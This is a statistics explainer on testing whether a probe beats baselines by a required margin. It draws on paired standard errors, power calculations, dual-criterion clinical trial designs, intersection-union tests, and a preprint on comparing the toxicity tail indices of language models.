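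### The error of a margin

Both scores in a margin contain error, but much of it cancels because the probe and the baseline usually label the same examples. Examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the margin. Let *b* be the share of examples that only the probe gets right and *c* the share that only the baseline gets right.

Each example then adds 1 to the probe's lead with probability *b*, subtracts 1 with probability *c*, and otherwise adds 0. The average is *b − c*, which is the margin. The average of the squares is *b + c*, so the variance for one example is *b + c − (b − c)²*. For *n* independent examples, the standard error of the margin is

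*SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]*.

If a test has 80 examples, with *b* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.10, the probe alone is right on 16 and the baseline alone on 8, so the margin is ten points. The standard error is √(0.29 / 80), or 6.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −2 to 22 points. This probe meets a ten-point margin, but the data don't rule out that the baseline is slightly better.

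If the accuracies are 75% and 65%, treating them as results from two separate test sets would give a standard error of 7.2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever it is practical and gives a version for questions in related groups. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends it because it makes a comparison more sensitive without new data.

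The standard error of the margin depends on how often the probe and the baseline disagree, so it cannot be calculated from the two accuracies alone. Here the margin is ten points. If the baseline is never right where the probe is wrong, *b* is 0.10, *c* is 0, and the standard error is 3.4 points. If the two disagree on 60% of the examples, the most that these accuracies allow, *b* is 0.35, *c* is 0.25, and the standard error is 8.6 points. Researchers therefore need to report *b* and *c*, or the interval itself.

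The same quantities determine how large a test set has to be. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there. For 80% power to show that a margin is above zero, the number of examples must be about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²*.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *b* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.10, the required sample is about 230 examples, almost three times the 80 in the example. Detecting a true margin of five points with the same amount of disagreement would require about 930.

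### Three rules for a ten-point margin

Three rules could be described as "the probe must beat the baseline by ten points" or "the probe must clearly beat the baseline". Reblitz-Richardson requires an observed margin of at least ten points. Sion requires the interval for the margin to lie above zero, as do Sadhu and colleagues. A third rule requires the whole interval to lie above ten points. The table shows the smallest observed margin that passes each rule when the probe and the baseline disagree on 30% of the examples.

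| Rule | Margin needed, 80 examples | Margin needed, 400 examples | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed margin of at least 10 points | 10.0 | 10.0 | observed leads too small to matter |
| 95% interval above zero | 11.7 | 5.3 | leads that luck could explain |
| 95% interval above 10 points | 21.1 | 15.2 | true leads of 10 points or less |

The next table gives the probability of passing each rule for different true margins. The figures are approximate, and those for 80 examples can be off by a few percentage points because each example changes the margin by 1.25 points.

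| True margin | Observed ≥ 10, *n* = 80 | Interval above 0, *n* = 80 | Interval above 10, *n* = 80 | Observed ≥ 10, *n* = 400 | Interval above 0, *n* = 400 | Interval above 10, *n* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 21% | 14% | 0.4% | 3% | 45% | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 50% | 39% | 3% | 50% | 96% | 3% |
| 15 points | 80% | 71% | 15% | 97% | over 99% | 48% |
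| 20 points | 96% | 93% | 43% | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

The observed-margin rule requires the same margin regardless of the size of the test set. With 80 examples, a probe with a true lead of five points passes about 20% of the time, and whenever it passes, its observed lead is at least twice its true lead. With 400 examples, it passes 3% of the time.

Requiring an interval above zero keeps false passes near 3% at both sizes. But with enough data, even a tiny lead passes. At 30% disagreement, an observed one-point lead passes with about 11,500 examples.

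Only an interval entirely above ten points supports the claim that the true margin exceeds ten. A probe with a true margin of 15 points needs about 870 test examples to meet this requirement 80% of the time. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes an equivalent approach for cases such as some vaccine trials, where a drug must have at least a minimum effect. The trial can then try to reject the null hypothesis that the effect is no larger than the minimum, rather than the usual one that the drug has no effect.

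### Two criteria in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have also combined an observed minimum with a significance test. *Beyond p-values* (Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander, 2019) describes a dual-criterion design for phase II trials, the mid-sized studies that help a company decide whether to continue developing a drug. The result must be statistically significant, and the estimated effect must reach a "decision value" that clinicians choose in advance.

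These two requirements coincide at one sample size. For a decision value *m* and a variance of *σ²* per observation, an estimate of exactly *m* becomes significant at

*n = σ² z² / m²*,

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the probe with 30% disagreement, *σ²* is 0.29 and *m* is 0.10, so *n* is about 112. Below that number, an observed ten-point margin is not enough to exclude zero, and significance is the stricter requirement. Above it, the ten-point minimum is stricter.

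One example is a lung cancer trial whose criteria were a one-sided p-value of at most 0.1 and an estimated hazard ratio of at most 0.70. The hazard ratio compares how quickly the disease progresses or patients die with and without the new drug, so values below 1 favour the drug. The formula gave a minimum of 52 events (progressions or deaths), and the researchers planned for 70.

| True hazard ratio | Passes with 52 events | Passes with 70 events |
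|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| 0.6 | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 0.7 (decision value) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| 1.0 (no effect) | 9.9% | 6.8% |

More data raises the chance of passing for drugs that are better than the decision value and lowers it for worse ones. For a drug exactly at the decision value, the chance stays at 50%, because the estimate is equally likely to fall on either side. Roychoudhury and colleagues report that some reviewers mistook this for a sign that a study was too small. They argue that this is correct for a drug exactly on the boundary. The same is true of a probe with a true margin of exactly ten points.

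Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, shows that a trial with 80% power for a given effect has only 50% power if the estimate must also be at least as large as that effect. In the probe example, 230 test examples give an 80% chance of showing that a true ten-point margin is above zero. Also requiring the observed margin to reach ten points reduces this chance to 50%. Senn recommends setting the required estimate at about 0.7 of the planned effect, here seven points, because any significant result is already that large. He also warns that observing a relevant difference does not show that the true difference is as large.

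Roychoudhury and colleagues treat a trial that meets only one criterion as inconclusive, and Wang, Chi and Lin (2025) include an explicit inconclusive region in a later design. Probing studies could use the same category. The probe with a ten-point margin and an interval from −2 to 22 would be inconclusive, and more test examples could resolve the result. A probe with a clearly positive margin of six points would also meet only one criterion, but more examples would probably confirm that its margin is too small.

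### Requiring every test to pass

Running more tests usually raises the risk of a false pass, but the effect depends on how researchers combine the results. If a drug counts as effective when any one of ten independent tests succeeds, and each test has a 2.5% false-pass rate, the overall false-pass rate is about 22%, according to the FDA guidance. Taking the best of 16 layers raises the risk in the same way.

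Requiring all the tests to pass has the opposite effect. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers a buyer who accepts a product only if it meets every standard, such as the strength, colourfastness and fire resistance of an upholstery fabric. The buyer tests each property separately with a false-pass rate of at most *α*. Berger proves that the overall false-pass rate is also at most *α*, with no correction for the number of tests.

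If the fabric should be rejected, it fails at least one standard, perhaps fire resistance. To be accepted by mistake, it has to pass the fire test, which happens with probability at most *α*. Having to pass the other tests too cannot raise that probability. The worst case is a fabric that just misses one standard and easily meets all the others. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union (the fabric fails at least one standard) and acceptance requires an intersection (it passes every test).

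Sion's requirement that a probe beat all four baselines is such a test, so it needs no correction for false passes from using four baselines. But the proof applies only if each part has a known false-pass rate. A joint gate on observed scores has no such guarantee, because a probe whose true accuracy is just below 0.70 meets the accuracy threshold almost half the time. The gate still cannot pass a probe more often than its stricter condition does. With 16 independent examples and one layer, a probe without signal passes the 0.70 threshold 3.8% of the time, so it passes the joint gate at most that often.

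Requiring a probe to pass every test lowers power. If a good probe has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes two tests 64% of the time and four tests 41% of the time. Restoring 80% overall power with four tests would require about 95% power on each, which takes roughly 60% more examples. In practice the loss is usually smaller because every margin uses the same probe score, so a lucky or unlucky score affects all the tests together. Overall power still cannot exceed that of the least powerful test, so one noisy baseline can make a good probe fail.

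### A two-part rule on simulated data

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how often a two-part rule passes when the true effect is known. The study does not use probes. Zhou tests whether language models that write equally toxic text on average can differ in their tail index, a number that describes how quickly extreme scores become rarer. The rule counts two models as different only if the 95% intervals for their tail indices do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

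Zhou tested this rule on simulated data, with 80 pairs of samples for each combination of true difference and sample size (the number of extreme scores per model).

| True difference | How often the rule passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | at most 4% at any sample size |
| 0.05 | at most 9% at any sample size |
| 0.10 (the minimum) | levels off near 46% |
| 0.15 | 79% with 1,000 extreme scores, 90% with 1,500 |
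| 0.20 | 61% with 500 extreme scores, 94% with 1,000 |

A probe rarely passes the rule when there is no difference, and the rule's power at the minimum effect is about one half, as in the clinical trials. With 80 simulations, a rate of 46% has a standard error of almost six percentage points, so it is consistent with 50%. Power reaches 80% only at about 1.5 times the minimum effect. Zhou therefore advises researchers to choose a sample size for an effect 1.5 times the smallest one they would publish.

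Part of this strictness comes from comparing two separate intervals. If both estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart. If the estimates are also independent, a 95% interval for their difference excludes zero when they are only 2.77 standard errors apart. Requiring the intervals for a probe and its baseline not to overlap therefore sets a stricter standard than the usual 5% test. The gap between the two standards is even wider when the probe and baseline label the same examples.

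The preprint also shows how each part of the rule can fail on real data. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input appeared to change its tail index by 0.28, almost three times the minimum effect. The full rule would have rejected this result because the intervals overlapped. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. In another analysis, Zhou tried five definitions of an extreme score. One pair of models met both requirements under only one definition, with a difference of 0.139. Zhou rejected that result because one model's estimate changed too much between neighbouring definitions.

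Only one pair of models in the final analysis was similar enough in average and extreme toxicity for a fair comparison. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just below the minimum, and the intervals overlapped. Because the rule misses a true difference of 0.10 about half the time, Zhou concludes only that the study detected no difference as large as the minimum, and leaves open whether a smaller one exists.
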